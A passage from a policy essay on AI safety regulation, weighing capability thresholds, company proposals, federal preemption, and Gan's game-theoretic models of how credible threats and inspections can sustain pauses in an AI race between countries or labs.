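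The principles leave the hardest choices to others. Amodei proposes no values for the capability thresholds, so nobody can yet tell whether the thresholds would stop any particular model. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that a law could specify a report that xAI or Meta could not easily game. He also asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough.

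On the same day, OpenAI proposed capability limits that would rise as safety improved. According to UA.News, it did not explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that labs calculate it differently, so a common threshold would first need a common test. As it stands, the proposal includes no way to enforce the limits.

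A federal law could also loosen the limits on developers if it replaced stricter state laws with weak rules. Amodei says federal rules should set a minimum that states can exceed, and should not shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. His company, Anthropic, has been less clear in its lobbying. A draft bill it had been promoting leaked in October, and UA.News reports that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including its treatment of state laws. Critics accuse Anthropic of trying to write rules that would hold back its competitors.

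The White House Accord of September 2026, which its signatories called only morally binding, binds companies much less firmly than a federal law would. Judging by Gan's model of racing labs, the accord may change little, because it doesn't reduce the prize for finishing first or set a common speed. A lab that kept to it would have the same incentive to speed up as before. The embedded evaluators it calls for might still give companies better information about their rivals, and so help them reach an agreement that does limit speed.

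### When a threat to resume is not credible

Where no law applies to everyone, each side may have to rely on threatening to resume racing if the other does. *Agreements Have a Clock*, also by Gan, tests this threat in a model of two countries that have agreed to pause, with one six months ahead of the other. Each country continues its safety research and pays for inspections that may catch the other secretly advancing.

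A country that catches its rival can restart its own program or keep waiting. If it restarts, it has a chance to win back some control over the future, but it also pays for the development and makes a catastrophe more likely. It will restart only if

(1 − *p*₂) × *K* > *c* + (*p*₂ − *p*₁) × *Y*

where *p*₁ is the probability of catastrophe if the rival advances alone and *p*₂ is the probability if both advance. *K* is the value of the control it would regain, *c* is the extra cost of development, and *Y* is what survival is worth to it apart from control.

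In Gan's main example, *K* is 2, *c* is 0.6, *Y* is 1, and the two probabilities are 20 and 40 percent. The left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.8, so the threat is credible. If a race carried an 80 percent probability of catastrophe, the left side would fall to 0.4, which is less than the cost of development alone. The country would then do better to keep waiting, and its rival would know this, so inspections would not deter violations even if they caught every one.

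When the threat is credible, even patchy inspections can deter cheating. At the start of the pause in the main example, a 32 percent chance of catching a violation in time is enough. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later can move faster. The follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. Inspectors therefore have to check more and more often to catch it in time. Eventually the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to the countries that pay for them.

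| Probability of catastrophe in a race | When the agreement can be supported |
|---|---|
| 40% (main example) | From the start to month 18.9 |
| 80% | From month 6.1 to month 10.4 |
| 28% | From the start to month 0.1 |

With an 80 percent probability of catastrophe, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, so the countries would have to keep to the pause until then without a credible threat. A little over four months later, the inspections become too expensive. With a 28 percent probability, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that the countries will pay very little for inspections. In that case, the agreement could last until month 5.3 if inspections cost half as much.

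These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and the model describes countries. Companies in one country have a government that could punish cheating, so they need not rely on each other's threats. But the gap between the leading American companies is smaller than the gap between the two countries in the main example. In the model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months. That rules out an agreement at the model's usual inspection cost, though one could begin if inspections cost half as much. Evaluators who already worked inside the companies might reduce the cost.

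### The case against binding too tightly

A developer that can't escape its promise also can't correct a badly chosen trigger, such as one that would have missed the break-ins of 2026. A trigger can also fire when stopping would do harm.

In Gan's example, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, with research computing moved to safety, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. The same kind of pause becomes less useful the later it begins, and after month 16.7 it increases the risk. By then the lab has a very dangerous model, which it keeps running during the pause, and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. A capability trigger tends to fire late, because it fires only once the dangerous model exists. This is a reason to set triggers early, and to promise to take the model out of use as well as stop building the next one.

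A strict rule can also backfire if it binds only one side. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a monthly risk ceiling on the leader lowers the danger from the leader's own AI but, while the follower races, raises the total probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The leader slows down mainly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower, which has worse safeguards, catches up. A rule that limits the leader's capability research to 5 percent of its computing power throughout and gives safety research 25 percent lowers the total probability to 41 percent. Both results optimistically assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes.

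In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI at some point and warns that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice. He argues that endorsing the idea is much easier than defending any of the flawed mechanisms for carrying it out. He therefore wants better mechanisms worked out now, because policymakers will otherwise rush into a bad one.

One compromise is to let a developer revise its trigger but bind it to a procedure for doing so. A company could allow itself to tighten a trigger immediately but to loosen one only after a year's public notice. If Anthropic had followed such a rule, the promise it withdrew in February 2026 would have stayed in force until February 2027, and outsiders would have had a year to object or to press for a law. A company that could cancel the notice period at will would be no more bound than before, so the period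 would need to be protected by a law or a certificate of incorporation.
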